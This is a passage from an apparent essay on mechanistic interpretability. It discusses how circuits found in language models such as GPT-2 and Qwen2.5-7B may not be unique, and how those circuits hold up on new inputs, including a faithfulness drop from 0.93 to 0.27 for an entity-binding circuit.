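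The weights always provide such an exact description, but in a large network it may be a list of thousands of numbers. Replacing the list with a short phrase like "copies names" makes the account understandable, but other phrases may then fit equally well.

Comparing what the parts do can also show that circuits that look different contain the same mechanism. In the largest network in the copying study, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads belonged to the core shared by every condition. The connections specific to one band more often involved heads that attended to the first token or spread their attention widely. An explanation in terms of previous-token heads and induction heads would therefore be much the same for all fifteen of that network's circuits. These labels rest mainly on attention patterns, so they would be more convincing if copying tests on the individual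 heads supported them.

The two GPT-2 subgraphs that share 4.1% of their connections should be treated the same way. They might use many of the same heads by different routes, or different heads that do the same thing, and the overlap in connections doesn't show which. A realist would check what the heads in each subgraph copy, and whether the selected connections carry the name when the whole network is running. If only one subgraph passes, the other is an artefact of the search. If both pass, both are real but incomplete, so a full explanation should include them together.

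### Using a circuit on new inputs

Pragmatists also have to worry about non-uniqueness when they apply a circuit to untested inputs, because circuits that make the same predictions on the tested prompts may disagree on others. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B using prompts that asked about the first item in a list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth item.

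The certificates from He and colleagues don't remove this risk, since they apply only to the kind of prompts the experimenter sampled. A correct certificate for questions about the first item would give no assurance for questions about the eighth.

A researcher who knows what the parts do can use that to choose which changes to test. For example, changing the order of a list should matter more if a head finds the right item by its place than if it matches the name of the box. But a single description may cover only some of the prompts. Rai and colleagues cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier researchers had described one circuit. Even a well-tested description can fail on new inputs, as Gao and Gao's rule for reader heads did on longer prompts.

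The direct check is to run the circuit on a sample of the new inputs and compare it with the whole network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also recommends running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. This protects against noise in the search, but not against a change in mechanism. If all the searches use prompts about the first item, they may all find a circuit that fails on prompts about the eighth.
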